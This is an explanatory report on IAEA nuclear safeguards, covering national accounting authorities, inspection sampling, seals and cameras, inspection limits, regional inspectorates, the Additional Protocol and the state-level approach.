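The IAEA recommends that a state's safeguards authority be independent of the organisations it regulates. A state with a reactor, for example, should not give that role to the reactor's operator. The operator would be judging its own measurements and could easily blame any discrepancy on measurement error.

Independence depends partly on who pays the authority and who can dismiss its head. One country moved its authority from the ministry of trade and energy, which had ties to the nuclear industry, to the environment ministry. In another, the government cannot dismiss the director general, who must still report to parliament every year. States also have a practical reason to keep operators separate from the national accounting system, because under INFCIRC/153 the operators' independence from it is one of the factors that determine how intensively the IAEA inspects.

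A national accounting authority can be independent of every operator and still take orders from the government. If ministers decided to divert plutonium, they could tell the authority to approve false accounts. The IAEA therefore takes its own measurements, even where the national system is excellent.

### How well states do it

Many authorities are very small. In a survey of five published by the IAEA, each had two to five operational staff working on safeguards, who spent about 20% to 60% of their time on it. One authority with five such staff was responsible for more than 21,000 batches of material at its country's facilities. Two of the five authorities, both in countries with little nuclear material, carried out no national inspections.

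In 2018, according to the IAEA, a quarter of states had no established authority or no contact who responded to the agency, and in another quarter the authority did not respond satisfactorily to its requests. Some authorities lacked legal powers, technical skill or independence from operators. By March 2019, 12 states had still not sent a total of 36 physical inventory listings and material balance reports due for 2018, and 18 states had sent more than a fifth of their accounting reports over 40 days late. The IAEA had seen only modest improvement in the effectiveness of national authorities over the previous few years.

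These figures count states, so a country with a few hospital sources counts as much as Japan. In the same year, 78% of the nuclear material under safeguards was in 67 states where the agency had found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity and had been able to reduce routine inspections. But most of the missing stock reports concerned nuclear facilities, while about 40% concerned small holdings elsewhere, such as in hospitals and laboratories.

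The IAEA's advisory service, ISSAS, has offered reviews since 2004 to states that want to improve their accounting systems. A team of agency staff and outside experts spends three to seven working days examining the country's laws, its authority and the accounts at its plants, and then recommends changes (IAEA, 2021). The agency stresses that a mission is not an inspection, which probably makes it easier for officials to admit to problems. But the service visits only countries that ask, and a government that benefits from vague accounts is unlikely to do so. By October 2021, ISSAS had completed 24 missions in 23 countries, or roughly one in eight of the states under safeguards.

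A newer programme, COMPASS, helps states build up their accounting systems and the authorities that run them. In 2024 the IAEA began a new cycle with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana, according to a summary by JAEA, Japan's state nuclear research agency. In November 2026 Massimo Aparo, head of the IAEA's safeguards department, listed the completion of the programme's first regular cycle among the agency's recent achievements, Xinhua reported.

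## How does the IAEA check a state's accounts without redoing them?

The IAEA starts with a state's accounts and tests them with its own measurements. Its model agreement, INFCIRC/153, requires it both to make full use of the national accounting system and to include "independent measurements and observations" in its verification, so well-kept records alone cannot satisfy the inspectors.

The agency relies on states' accounts because it could not produce them itself. The IAEA reports that in 2023 it had 848 staff in its safeguards department and was responsible for 235,939 significant quantities of nuclear material at 1,367 facilities and other locations. Inspectors would also learn little from measuring the plutonium in a store unless the state had said how much should be there. By 3 September 2025, Iran had sent no accounting reports on any of its facilities since the military attacks that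 June, the IAEA (2025) reported, so the agency had no current figures to check.

The IAEA needs its own measurements because a government can make false accounts balance. Consider again the plutonium fuel plant with a closing stock of 517 kg and 3 kg unaccounted for. Suppose the government removes 8 kg, a significant quantity, and orders the staff to keep reporting 517 kg. The accounts still show 3 kg unaccounted for. The plant's records, the state's reports and the annual balance all agree because the same government controls them, so the IAEA has to measure the plutonium to find that only 509 kg is left.

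### A routine inspection

Suppose two inspectors visit this plant at the end of December, when the staff take the physical inventory. They start in the office by comparing the state's reports with the plant's accounts, and the accounts with documents such as weighing slips and shipping papers. Then they take the list of batches to the storage area, count the containers and check their identity numbers. This would reveal a missing container, but not one that someone had emptied and refilled with sand.

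The inspectors choose containers at random and measure their contents with portable detectors. Uranium and plutonium give off gamma rays at known energies, and plutonium also gives off neutrons. A reading can take only minutes and the container stays shut, but the result may be off by several per cent.

For a few containers, inspectors want a more accurate measurement. A plant worker draws a small sample while they watch, and they take a duplicate for the agency. The duplicate goes to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, or to another member of a network that includes 26 qualified laboratories, some of them in China, Russia and the United States. The agency runs regular comparison exercises between the laboratories, which should show if one produces unreliable results, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*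 (2025). Shipping radioactive samples takes time, so at enrichment plants inspectors can use a system called COMPUCEA to measure uranium on site.

INFCIRC/153 also lets the inspectors test the plant's own instruments. They can watch the staff calibrate a scale, or ask the plant's laboratory to analyse a sample whose composition the agency already knows. If the laboratory gets that sample wrong, its other results are doubtful. Before leaving, the inspectors check the seals and service the cameras.

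The agency later compares its measurements with the operator's and tells the state its conclusions about each material balance area. It routinely writes a material balance evaluation for every plant that handles more than one significant quantity in loose form, such as powder or liquid.

### How many containers to measure

Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans, each containing 0.8 kg of plutonium. A government could take 8 kg by emptying ten cans and refilling them with something else. The inspectors need to find only one of those ten to expose the fraud.

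If they measure *n* cans at random out of *N*, a particular can has a chance of *n*/*N* of landing in the sample and a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping. The chance that all *d* falsified cans escape is therefore about (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*d*</sup>. The inspectors decide how large a risk of missing the whole diversion they will accept, call it *β*, and solve for the size of the sample:

*n* ≈ *N*(1 − *β*<sup>1/*d*</sup>)

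- *n* is the number of items to measure.
- *N* is the number of items in the store.
- *d* is the number of falsified items among them.
- *β* is the accepted chance of missing every falsified item, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − *β*.

For a 90% chance of finding at least one of ten falsified cans, *β* is 0.1, and the inspectors must measure about 1,000 × (1 − 0.1<sup>1/10</sup>) = 206 cans. A 50% chance takes only 67 measurements, while a 99% chance takes 369. The last few percentage points take many more measurements, and an agency that mainly wants to deter cheating may decide it can do without them.

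The number of items inspectors must measure also depends heavily on how much material each item holds. If a single can contained a significant quantity, a cheat would need to falsify only one, and inspectors would have to measure 900 of the 1,000 cans to have a 90% chance of finding it. Smaller items are easier to police because a cheat has to tamper with more of them to divert the same amount.

A careful cheat could instead take 8 g from every can, or 1% of its contents. Any can the inspectors picked would then be falsified, but a portable detector would probably not be precise enough to show the difference. So inspectors take rough measurements of many items and accurate measurements of a few. If the accurate measurements averaged 8 g below the label, the agency could multiply by the 1,000 cans and estimate that the store was 8 kg short.

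The formula holds only if measuring a falsified can always exposes it. If a measurement does so only 80% of the time, the same 206 measurements give an 83% chance of detection instead of 90%. The choice of cans also has to be unpredictable. An operator who knew the sample in advance could empty ten of the other 794, so the inspectors should draw the sample only after the operator has committed to a list of the contents.

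### Seals and cameras

A measurement shows what a container held on one day. Seals and cameras let inspectors keep relying on that measurement after they leave, which the IAEA calls maintaining "continuity of knowledge". The seals are meant to reveal tampering rather than prevent it, and anyone with a pair of cutters can remove one. If inspectors measure a container in January, seal it and find the seal intact in December, they have much less reason to measure it again.

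For decades inspectors had to send the agency's standard metal seals back to Vienna for examination, but they can examine the replacement seals on site. By mid-2025 the agency had also installed a new type of electronic seal at eight facilities in four states. In stores with many containers, it can put a laser curtain around the whole area to detect anyone who enters, instead of sealing each container separately. Five facilities had such curtains at the end of 2024.

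Inspectors have to review the pictures that cameras take between visits. The IAEA has authorised image-recognition software for this job at seven Canadian facilities and says it substantially reduces review time. Many instruments also send their data directly to the agency's offices, so inspectors do not have to travel to collect it and staff can spot a failing device early. The agency monitored 165 facilities this way in 2023. Its cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems worked in more than 99.9% of uses in the year to June 2025. They were particularly valuable in Ukraine, where the war kept inspectors from reaching some facilities.

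Under INFCIRC/153, the state must agree before the agency installs permanent instruments and seals, and the two sides write them into the Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed rules that accompany each safeguards agreement. The equipment sits in a building the state controls. If a camera loses power, the inspectors may have to measure the material again, because they don't know what happened to it while the camera was off.

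### Where inspectors may go, and how much warning they give

During routine inspections, inspectors have a right to see only the plant's records and its "strategic points". The agency chooses these points by studying the plant's design, including its layout, its equipment and the route nuclear material takes through it. A loading bay or a storage vault might be a strategic point. Together, the points must give the agency all the information it needs to apply safeguards under normal conditions.

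Access is wider when an agreement first takes effect. Until the two sides have settled the strategic points, inspectors may go anywhere that the state's initial report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material is present. A state can ask for tighter limits later if it decides that unusual circumstances require them. It must then work out with the agency how inspectors can still do their job, and the Director General reports each arrangement to the Board.

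Strategic points protect commercial secrets and save the inspectors time, but choosing them well depends on complete and accurate design information. If the operator leaves a pipe off the drawings, none of the agreed points may cover it. Inspectors can visit a plant to compare it with its drawings, but they cannot use a routine inspection to search for a building that the state never declared. The Additional Protocol's complementary access later narrowed this gap.

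The agency usually has to announce its visits. It gives 24 hours' notice at the more sensitive plants and a week at others. The shorter notice makes sense because a state could turn plutonium into a weapon much faster than low-enriched uranium. A week might also give a dishonest operator time to borrow plutonium from another plant and fill empty cans.

Paragraph 84 allows the agency to carry out some of its routine inspections without notice, choosing them at random. But it must still take account of the plant's operating schedule and, whenever practicable, tell the state in advance the general periods in which to expect inspections.

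Random visits work best against cheating that stays visible for a long time. Suppose the agency makes four unannounced visits a year, spread at random over 250 working days. If a diversion is visible for only ten days, the chance that at least one visit falls in that period is about 15%. If it is visible for 60 days, the chance is about 67%. If the operator had a week's notice and could hide the evidence in that time, the chance of detecting the diversion could be close to zero in both cases.

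### A ceiling on inspections

States also wanted protection from excessive inspection. INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to keep the number, length and intensity of routine inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards, and paragraph 80 sets a yearly maximum, measured in person-days. A person-day allows one inspector up to eight hours in a facility, and 300 person-days make a person-year.

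For most plants the maximum depends on *E*, the larger of the plant's stock and its annual throughput, measured in "effective kilograms". One kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. Uranium enriched to 1% or more counts as its weight in kilograms times the square of its enrichment, so 100 kg at 90% is 81 effective kilograms and 100 kg at 4% is 0.16.

| Facility | Most routine inspection allowed in a year | Example |
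|---|---|---|
| Any facility with no more than 5 effective kilograms | One inspection | 5 kg of uranium enriched to 90% (*E* = 4.05): one inspection |
| Larger reactors and sealed stores | 50 person-days for each | 12 reactors: 600 person-days in total |
| Other plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √*E* person-days, or 450 if that is higher | 2,500 kg of plutonium (*E* = 2,500): 1,500 person-days |
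| All other plants | 100 + 0.4 × *E* person-days | 500 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4% (*E* = 800): 420 person-days |

The 1,500 person-days in the third example are enough for four inspectors to be at the plant every day of the year. The plutonium fuel plant with about 520 kg could receive up to 680 person-days.

Inspection effort grows with the square root of the amount of plutonium, so a plant with four times as much gets only twice as much inspection. The largest plants therefore get the least inspection per kilogram. They are also where the most material could go missing without showing up in the accounts, because measurement uncertainty grows roughly in proportion to the amount of material. The agency has to make up the difference with seals, cameras and instruments that run unattended.

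For reactors, the inspection allowances add up to a total for the whole state, and the agency can use more of that total at one site than at another. A state that thinks the agency is focusing too heavily on particular facilities can ask for consultations. The state and the agency may also agree to change the maximum figures if the Board finds the change reasonable.

In practice, money probably limits inspections more than paragraph 80 does. According to the IAEA, inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, an average of about ten days for each facility or location. One plant that used its full 1,500 person-days would take up more than a tenth of the total.

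### How a state can reduce its inspections

Paragraph 81 lists what the agency should consider when it decides how much to inspect below the ceiling. Much of the list concerns the national accounting system, including whether the operators are independent of it, how promptly the state reports, how well its figures match the inspectors' measurements, and how much material is unaccounted for. A state that does well on these points should receive fewer or shorter inspections.

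The prospect of lighter inspection gives honest states a reason to invest in good accounting, but a dishonest state could do the same to keep inspectors away. The main protection against this is comparing the state's reports with the inspectors' own measurements. If the agency's samples disagree with the reports, the state's system no longer qualifies for lighter treatment, however immaculate the reports look. The agency must therefore keep taking some samples even in the best-run states.

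Other items on the list have little to do with the quality of the accounts. Sealed fuel assemblies need less inspection than powder, and low-enriched uranium needs less than plutonium. Trade also matters, because if a state sends its used fuel abroad for processing, the foreign plant's records provide a second account of the same material. To cheat, the state would need an accomplice at the plant.

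More recently, the agency has begun to plan inspections around the routes a state could take to obtain material for a bomb. Its analysts estimate how long each route would take and sort the routes into three groups: two years or less, two to five years, and five years or more. They assign more inspection to the shorter routes and to those that involve sensitive material such as plutonium. Because the estimates depend on a state's technical ability, a country with a large nuclear industry can still expect many visits even if it has a good compliance record.

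By June 2025 the agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, all of which had an Additional Protocol in force and had already received the agency's broader conclusion. The expected number of visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them, and the few increases were small.

### Euratom and ABACC

In two regions, another international inspectorate stands between the national authorities and the IAEA. The older one belongs to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which six countries founded in 1957. Its inspectors work for the European Commission. Operators in the European Union send their accounts directly to the Commission, which passes the required reports to the IAEA and can penalise operators that break the rules.

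This arrangement caused an argument when Euratom's members without nuclear weapons negotiated their safeguards agreement in the early 1970s. They already had Euratom's inspectors and did not want the IAEA's to repeat the work. Countries outside Euratom, notably the Soviet Union, objected that Western Europe would be inspecting itself. Under the agreement, signed in 1973, Euratom inspects and the IAEA verifies its findings, partly by watching Euratom's inspectors at work. Japan then insisted on terms as favourable as Euratom's before it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

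Inspectors from both bodies still often went to the same plant to do the same job. In 1992 the IAEA and the Commission agreed on a "New Partnership Approach" based on the principle of "one job, one person". If a container needed measuring, one inspector would measure it and both organisations would use the result. They would also share instruments, laboratories and training. The approach let the IAEA cut its inspection work in Euratom countries considerably, but each organisation continued to draw its own conclusions.

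Argentina and Brazil had both developed uranium enrichment outside international safeguards, and each worried about the other's intentions. In 1991 they created ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, under which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Most of the inspectors are on loan from their own countries' nuclear organisations. An agreement between the two states, ABACC and the IAEA took effect in 1994. It requires the two agencies to co-ordinate their work and avoid unnecessary duplication, but to reach separate conclusions.

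Both partnerships now extend to equipment and software. The IAEA and the European Commission developed a program for reviewing data from unattended instruments, and the IAEA authorised it for more than 20 additional facilities in the year to June 2025. They are also working on a near-real-time monitoring system for Finland's underground repository for used nuclear fuel. ABACC has contributed a method of sampling uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, and the IAEA has been testing it in three states.

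Sharing saves money but makes the IAEA's conclusions less independent. If both agencies use the same camera, a fault or a deliberate change affects both. The IAEA must be able to confirm for itself that the data are genuine, and it needs enough of its own measurements to notice if its partner is wrong. Operators see every repeated measurement as a waste of their time. INFCIRC/153 forbids only "unnecessary" duplication, and the two sides can easily disagree about which measurements are necessary.

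Regional bodies offer some protection against collusion that a national authority cannot. A German minister cannot order a Commission inspector to approve false accounts, and an Argentine inspector has good reason to examine a Brazilian enrichment plant closely. This protection is weaker when all the members of a regional body share an interest, and the IAEA's separate conclusion matters most in those cases. Argentina and Brazil, for instance, might both prefer to keep outsiders away from their enrichment technology.

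### Staff, inspections and money

The IAEA's totals for 2023 and those that Xinhua reported for 2025 show how much checking the system does.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifications in the field | 3,136 | nearly 3,000 |
| Seals verified | 26,000 | more than 24,000 |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,376 | nearly 1,400 |
| Samples collected | 1,165 | nearly 1,000 |
| Commercial satellite images acquired | 1,768 | more than 2,800 |

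The IAEA reports that it carried out more than 3,000 verifications in 2024. Fieldwork thus stayed roughly level or fell slightly, while the number of satellite images rose by more than half.

An undated IAEA brochure gives a core group of more than 275 inspectors, while heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives 350. The two figures may come from different years or cover different groups of staff. Either way, the 14,302 field days of 2023 come to only about 40 to 50 days per inspector. Inspectors spend much of their remaining time preparing, traveling, training and writing reports, and new inspectors spend their first six months on an introductory course. Only 11 people completed that course in the year to June 2025, which helps explain why the agency finds experienced inspectors hard to replace.

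Safeguards cost €190 million in 2023, or about €139,000 for each facility or location. Members paid €162 million through the regular budget, and the other €28 million came from extra contributions. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* puts the IAEA's whole regular budget, which also covers work on nuclear safety and development, at €442.1 million for 2026.

Equipment is a growing part of the cost. In mid-2025 the safeguards department was using about 55,600 items, from cameras to laboratory instruments, bought for more than €259 million. The department expects that, from the late 2020s, it will need more money to replace them than members have contributed in the past.

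## What did the Additional Protocol add, and why?

For the IAEA's first three decades, inspectors mainly checked that the nuclear material a state had declared was still where it should be. In 1991 they learned that Iraq had spent years on a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings beside the ones they were inspecting. The Additional Protocol, the agency's main response, requires a state to describe much more of its nuclear industry and lets inspectors into more places, within limits that protect commercial and security secrets.

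### Iraq in 1991

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972, and inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the research reactors' fuel and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium in other buildings at Tuwaitha, and the government was building production plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat.

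Routine inspections covered only the plant's records and the agreed strategic points, so inspectors had no right to look into those other buildings. INFCIRC/153 allowed a "special inspection" if the agency decided it lacked the information it needed, but the state had to agree to any wider access unless the Board declared it essential and urgent. The agency had never used the procedure to look for an undeclared plant, and it had little evidence that could have justified a request. Neither Iraq nor the countries whose companies sold it equipment had to report those sales.

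After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. In April 1991 it ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons work and admit inspectors to places it had not declared. That June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying calutron parts away from a military site near Fallujah, while Iraqi guards fired into the air. A calutron enriches uranium by sending charged atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply. The United States had used calutrons during the Second World War but dropped them for cheaper methods, so few experts expected to find them in Iraq. In July Iraq admitted to the programme, and the IAEA's Board found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement.

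No government would have accepted such powers in peacetime. The agency needed a weaker version that states would sign voluntarily.

### Programme 93+2

The Board first used the authority it already had. In February 1992 it reaffirmed the IAEA's right to conduct special inspections and asked states to submit the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Previously, states could wait until about six months before nuclear material arrived.

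In December 1993 the Secretariat started Programme 93+2, a plan to produce broader reforms within two years, in time for the 1995 conference that would decide whether to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Several states let the agency test new methods on their territory. From 1995 the agency introduced the measures that existing agreements allowed, such as taking environmental samples in places its inspectors could already enter.

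The remaining measures needed new legal authority. In 1996 the Board set up Committee 24 to write a model text. The committee had a draft ready by April 1997, and the Board approved it in May. Rosenthal and colleagues later reviewed the negotiations. Australia was the first country to sign the protocol, on 23 September 1997, according to a note introduced by Rames, an agency lawyer. Armenia, Georgia, Uruguay and the Philippines signed within a week.

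The foreword to the model text, INFCIRC/540, sets different terms for different kinds of state. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must accept every measure in the protocol, while each nuclear-weapon state accepts only the measures it decides would be useful in its own case. All five nuclear-weapon states now have a protocol in force on these terms. The agency may also negotiate protocols with other states willing to accept measures from the model. India, which has an item-specific agreement, has had such a protocol in force since 2014.

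### What a state must declare

Under INFCIRC/153, a state reports on its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Article 2 of the Additional Protocol, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, requires the state to declare related industrial activities as well.

The state must supply a map of each nuclear site and describe every building on it, including the building's use and, if they aren't obvious, its contents. At Tuwaitha, this rule would have forced Iraq either to admit what the other buildings were for or to lie about each one. Inspectors could then have asked to enter any building whose description looked doubtful.

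The state draws the boundary of a site, so it could try to leave out a building it does not want inspected. The protocol partly guards against this by letting the agency ask what goes on at a place outside the boundary if it suspects a connection with the site. The state must then make every reasonable effort to find out and reply.

States must also declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, such as testing an empty centrifuge. The requirement covers work that the government funds, authorises, controls or commissions, wherever it takes place. For private research, the state need only make every reasonable effort to report work on enrichment, reprocessing and the treatment of certain wastes. Basic science is exempt.

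A secret programme needs uranium, so the state must declare the location, status and estimated annual capacity of each uranium mine. It must also declare stocks of uranium that is not yet pure enough for full accounting, generally when they exceed ten tonnes, the weight of one significant quantity of natural uranium. Article 2 explicitly exempts this material from detailed accounting, so inspectors cannot draw up a balance as they would for plutonium at a fuel plant and can only check whether the declared figures are consistent with each other.

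The protocol also covers equipment. A state must report where and on what scale companies make items such as centrifuge rotor tubes, the fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium isotopes. It must also report exports of listed equipment every quarter, and the agency can ask the importing state to confirm a delivery. The two governments' accounts of the sale then have to match, which makes a purchase harder to hide. This check does not work if the seller's country has no protocol, or if a state can make the equipment itself.

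The first full declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol taking effect, with updates by 15 May each year. Governments must also set out their general plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years. A reprocessing plant missing from these plans would therefore be suspicious even before it was finished.

### Where inspectors may go

The protocol calls these visits complementary access. Article 4 says the agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" the new declarations, so inspectors cannot visit every listed building each year. They choose a few, or follow up on an inconsistency.

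The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and the activities it plans. If inspectors are already on a site for a routine inspection or to check a plant's design, they can ask to see another place there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Two hours is too short to dismantle a row of calutrons, but it may be long enough to remove a laptop or papers.

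What inspectors may do depends on the place:

| Place | Reason for the visit | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site | To check that nothing is undeclared | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, apply seals | No alternative allowed |
| Uranium mines and declared stocks outside full accounting | To check that nothing is undeclared | Look around, count, measure and sample material, read records, take environmental samples | No alternative allowed |
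| Former plants that the state says it has dismantled | To confirm that they are out of use | The same as on a nuclear site | No alternative allowed |
| Other declared places, such as an equipment factory | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Look around, take environmental samples, use detectors, read production and shipping records | Every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means |
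| Any other place the agency names | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples, then look around and use detectors if the samples do not settle the matter | Every reasonable effort at a neighbouring place or by other means |

The protocol gives inspectors a narrower right to visit undeclared places than the snap inspections news reports often describe. At a place the state has never mentioned, inspectors may at first only take samples, and only if the agency has a specific question. The agency must also give the state a chance to explain before it asks to visit, unless the delay would defeat the purpose. These steps protect governments from searches made without a specific reason, but they also warn a guilty government which building the agency is interested in.

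### Traces that are hard to remove

Environmental sampling makes such warnings less useful to a cheat. Work with uranium or plutonium scatters particles too small to see. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in individual particles. If an operator says that a plant has never enriched uranium above 5%, but a particle from its floor contains uranium enriched to 60%, the operator has to explain it. The particles settle in cracks, drains and air ducts, so they are hard to remove in 24 hours.

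A particle shows that nuclear material was once on a surface, but not necessarily who put it there, since it could have arrived on second-hand equipment from another country. Sampling also cannot detect work that has not yet involved nuclear material, such as designing a weapon or building centrifuges. To find such work, inspectors depend more on declarations and trade records.

Iran provides the best-known results. It applied the protocol provisionally from January 2016 until February 2021, according to the IAEA's status list, *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*. In those years inspectors used complementary access to sample places that Iran had not declared as nuclear sites. The IAEA's Director General told the Board in June 2025 that they had found man-made uranium particles at three of these places. Inspectors could not have found the particles by checking Iran's declared stocks, however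 carefully.

Article 9 also lets the agency sample air, water, soil and plants across a wide area to look for undeclared activity without a particular building in mind. The agency may not ask to do this until the Board has approved the method and its procedures.

### Protecting secrets

Giving inspectors more access can increase the risk that secrets leak. A competitor might want a plant's process, and another government might want its centrifuge design, which could help it build a bomb. INFCIRC/153 already had some protection against both. Paragraph 5 restricts what the agency may pass on and obliges it to take "every precaution" to protect confidential information. Under paragraph 8, the agency may require only the minimum information it needs. If the state considers a design particularly sensitive, analysts can study it in the state's own offices, so the agency has no copy that could leak.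 The state must then keep the design available for further study.

Article 15 of the protocol requires the agency to have a strict system for handling secrets, including conditions of employment for its staff and procedures for dealing with breaches. The Board approves this system and reviews it periodically. These rules cannot fully control what governments do with the reports they receive as Board members. Journalists have often obtained confidential reports on Iran soon after the agency sent them out.

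The protocol's other protection is managed access, in which the state and the agency agree on how inspectors can check a location without seeing protected information. Under Article 7, a state may request it to protect commercial secrets, to stop weapons-related knowledge from spreading, or to meet safety and security rules. The state can identify sensitive places when it submits its declaration. But the arrangements must still let the agency do whatever is necessary to give credible assurance that nothing at the location is undeclared.

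An imaginary company makes carbon-fibre rotor tubes for centrifuges at a factory away from any nuclear site. Its fibre-winding method is a valuable secret. The state has declared that the factory has four winding machines and can make 2,000 tubes a year. An analyst in Vienna then notices that the machines' manufacturer has publicly reported selling six of them to the company.

When the agency asks about this, the state replies that the company scrapped two machines after a fire. The agency isn't satisfied and gives 24 hours' notice of a visit to count the machines, read the records and take samples. The state asks for managed access. Before the inspectors arrive, staff turn off the control screens and cover the parts of each machine that guide the fibre, but leave the frames and serial numbers visible. In the production and shipping records, they hide prices and customers' names but not dates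 or numbers of tubes.

The inspectors look into every room big enough for a winding machine. In one room, they look from the doorway while a screen hides half-finished tubes that would reveal the winding pattern. They count four machines, match their serial numbers to the manufacturer's list and find a scrap dealer's receipt for the other two machines. The records show production of about 2,000 tubes a year, and the samples contain no enriched uranium. These checks give the inspectors good evidence that the declaration is correct without revealing how the tubes are wound.

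If the company had kept one large room locked, the inspectors could not have ruled out a fifth machine there. Because the factory is not on a nuclear site, the state could have offered other evidence, such as electricity bills or a video of the room, but the agency could have judged it insufficient.

Managed access works in this case because the number of machines is not secret. If the company also wanted to hide how many tubes it made, it could not conceal that number with sheets or screens and still let the inspectors check it. Inspectors in a data centre could face the same difficulty if an AI developer treats its total training compute as a trade secret.

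### The broader conclusion

Each year the agency reports its conclusion about each state. If a state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, the conclusion covers only the nuclear material the state declared. If the state also has a protocol, the agency can look for undeclared activity and may eventually reach the "broader conclusion", which covers all nuclear material in the state.

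The agency must find no sign that the state has diverted declared material or has undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. To judge this, it compares the state's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade information and other sources. This is harder to establish than a material balance, which has a calculated margin of error. If analysts find nothing suspicious, there may be nothing to find, or they may have looked in the wrong places.

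The evaluation can take many years. For 2024, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, including Morocco for the first time, 13 years after Morocco's protocol took effect. For another 61 states with protocols, it could draw only the narrower conclusion about declared material. States that receive the broader conclusion usually get fewer routine inspections in return, because the agency is more confident that they have no secret plant to process diverted material.

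A state can also lose the broader conclusion through no fault of its own. The European Union told the Board in June 2026 that the agency had again been unable to draw that conclusion for Ukraine, because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material. The agency had found nothing there that raised a proliferation concern. The public list looks the same whether or not a state is at fault, so it would be unfair to read a missing conclusion as an accusation.

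### Judging the whole country

Before the reforms, the IAEA planned inspections mostly plant by plant, so it treated similar reactors alike wherever they were. Its state-level approach instead starts with the country as a whole and how that country could obtain material for a bomb.

Two imaginary countries each have a fuel factory with the same stock of low-enriched uranium. Country A makes its own centrifuges, and analysts estimate it could build a hidden enrichment plant and produce a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium in 18 months. Country B has no such industry and would need six years. The agency therefore sets a higher detection goal for this route in Country A. Country A can expect more inspections, although neither country has done anything wrong.

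The agency then divides each route into steps and sets a target for detecting each step. It might use random inspections and cameras to catch the removal of uranium from the factory. It would rely more on complementary access and on information analysis done in Vienna to find the hidden plant. One visit can serve several targets, which saves inspectors' time.

Russia and some other states have objected that this approach could lead to unequal treatment. The staff's view of a country could depend on rumours, politics or intelligence from its rivals, and a government that other members dislike might face more inspections than a popular one with the same industry. Safeguards information is confidential, so the disliked government could not easily compare its treatment with the popular one's.

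The IAEA replied in its 2025 report that it can "differentiate between States without discrimination". It bases detection goals on a state's technical capabilities, its type of safeguards agreement and the agency's conclusion about that state. Between 2019 and 2024, it made the procedure more uniform. Experts from the European Commission and 13 countries, including Russia, Brazil and the United States, helped define a model hidden plant with standard processing times. Several levels of management and a committee review each country's plan. The agency also says the procedure gives it no new rights and that it consults the national authority on inspections.

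This reply is fairly convincing about the estimates of how long a route would take, since two analysts using the same model plant should reach similar results. It is less convincing about the broader conclusion, which influences the goals and depends on staff's judgment of incomplete and sometimes conflicting information. But plant-by-plant planning was hardly neutral, since it concentrated inspections in countries with large civilian industries, such as Canada, Germany and Japan, while Iraq, with only a few declared facilities, received very little attention.

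The agency plans to adapt the revised method for states with comprehensive agreements that have not received the broader conclusion. It will consider the nuclear-weapon states and states with item-specific agreements later. Applying the method to countries with unresolved questions will be a harder test of its fairness.

### Who has joined, and why others refuse

At the end of 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force, and another 12 had signed one that was not yet in force. The number in force may have risen to 146 in 2026. The European Union said in June that Guinea and Somalia had brought both a safeguards agreement and a protocol into force that year, but *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), by the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, mentions only safeguards agreements for the two countries.

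Some of the states that have signed the Additional Protocol but not brought it into force, such as Kiribati and Nauru, have tiny administrations and probably little to declare. Others have had plenty of time, including Belarus, Malaysia and Tunisia, which signed in 2005. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela have not signed, and several have substantial nuclear programmes or plans.

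Brazil accepts that states may choose to sign but opposes making the protocol the standard for all safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace. The European Union, by contrast, describes a comprehensive agreement plus a protocol as the current standard under the treaty. South Africa, which has a protocol, supports universal adoption but regards it as voluntary. A draft final document at the treaty's 2022 review conference called joining a "sovereign decision" but added that a protocol is legally binding once in force.

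Some states also resist the Additional Protocol out of resentment. States without nuclear weapons have already accepted inspections of all their peaceful nuclear material, and Brazil has long argued that they should not take on more duties while the nuclear-weapon states make so little progress on disarmament. Egypt has objected to accepting stricter checks while Israel remains outside the treaty. Brazil also wants to protect its enrichment technology. Managed access could reduce that concern, but not the complaint that the system is unequal.

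### Saudi Arabia's proposed alternative

In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia agreed on a civil nuclear deal that would let Saudi Arabia build reactors with American technology and enrich uranium. *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says* (Murphy, Reuters, 2026) reports that the deal does not require the Additional Protocol. Non-proliferation groups, including the Arms Control Association, criticised the omission.

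Saudi Arabia gave up its old-text small quantities protocol between July 2024 and June 2025, so the ordinary rules of its comprehensive agreement now apply.

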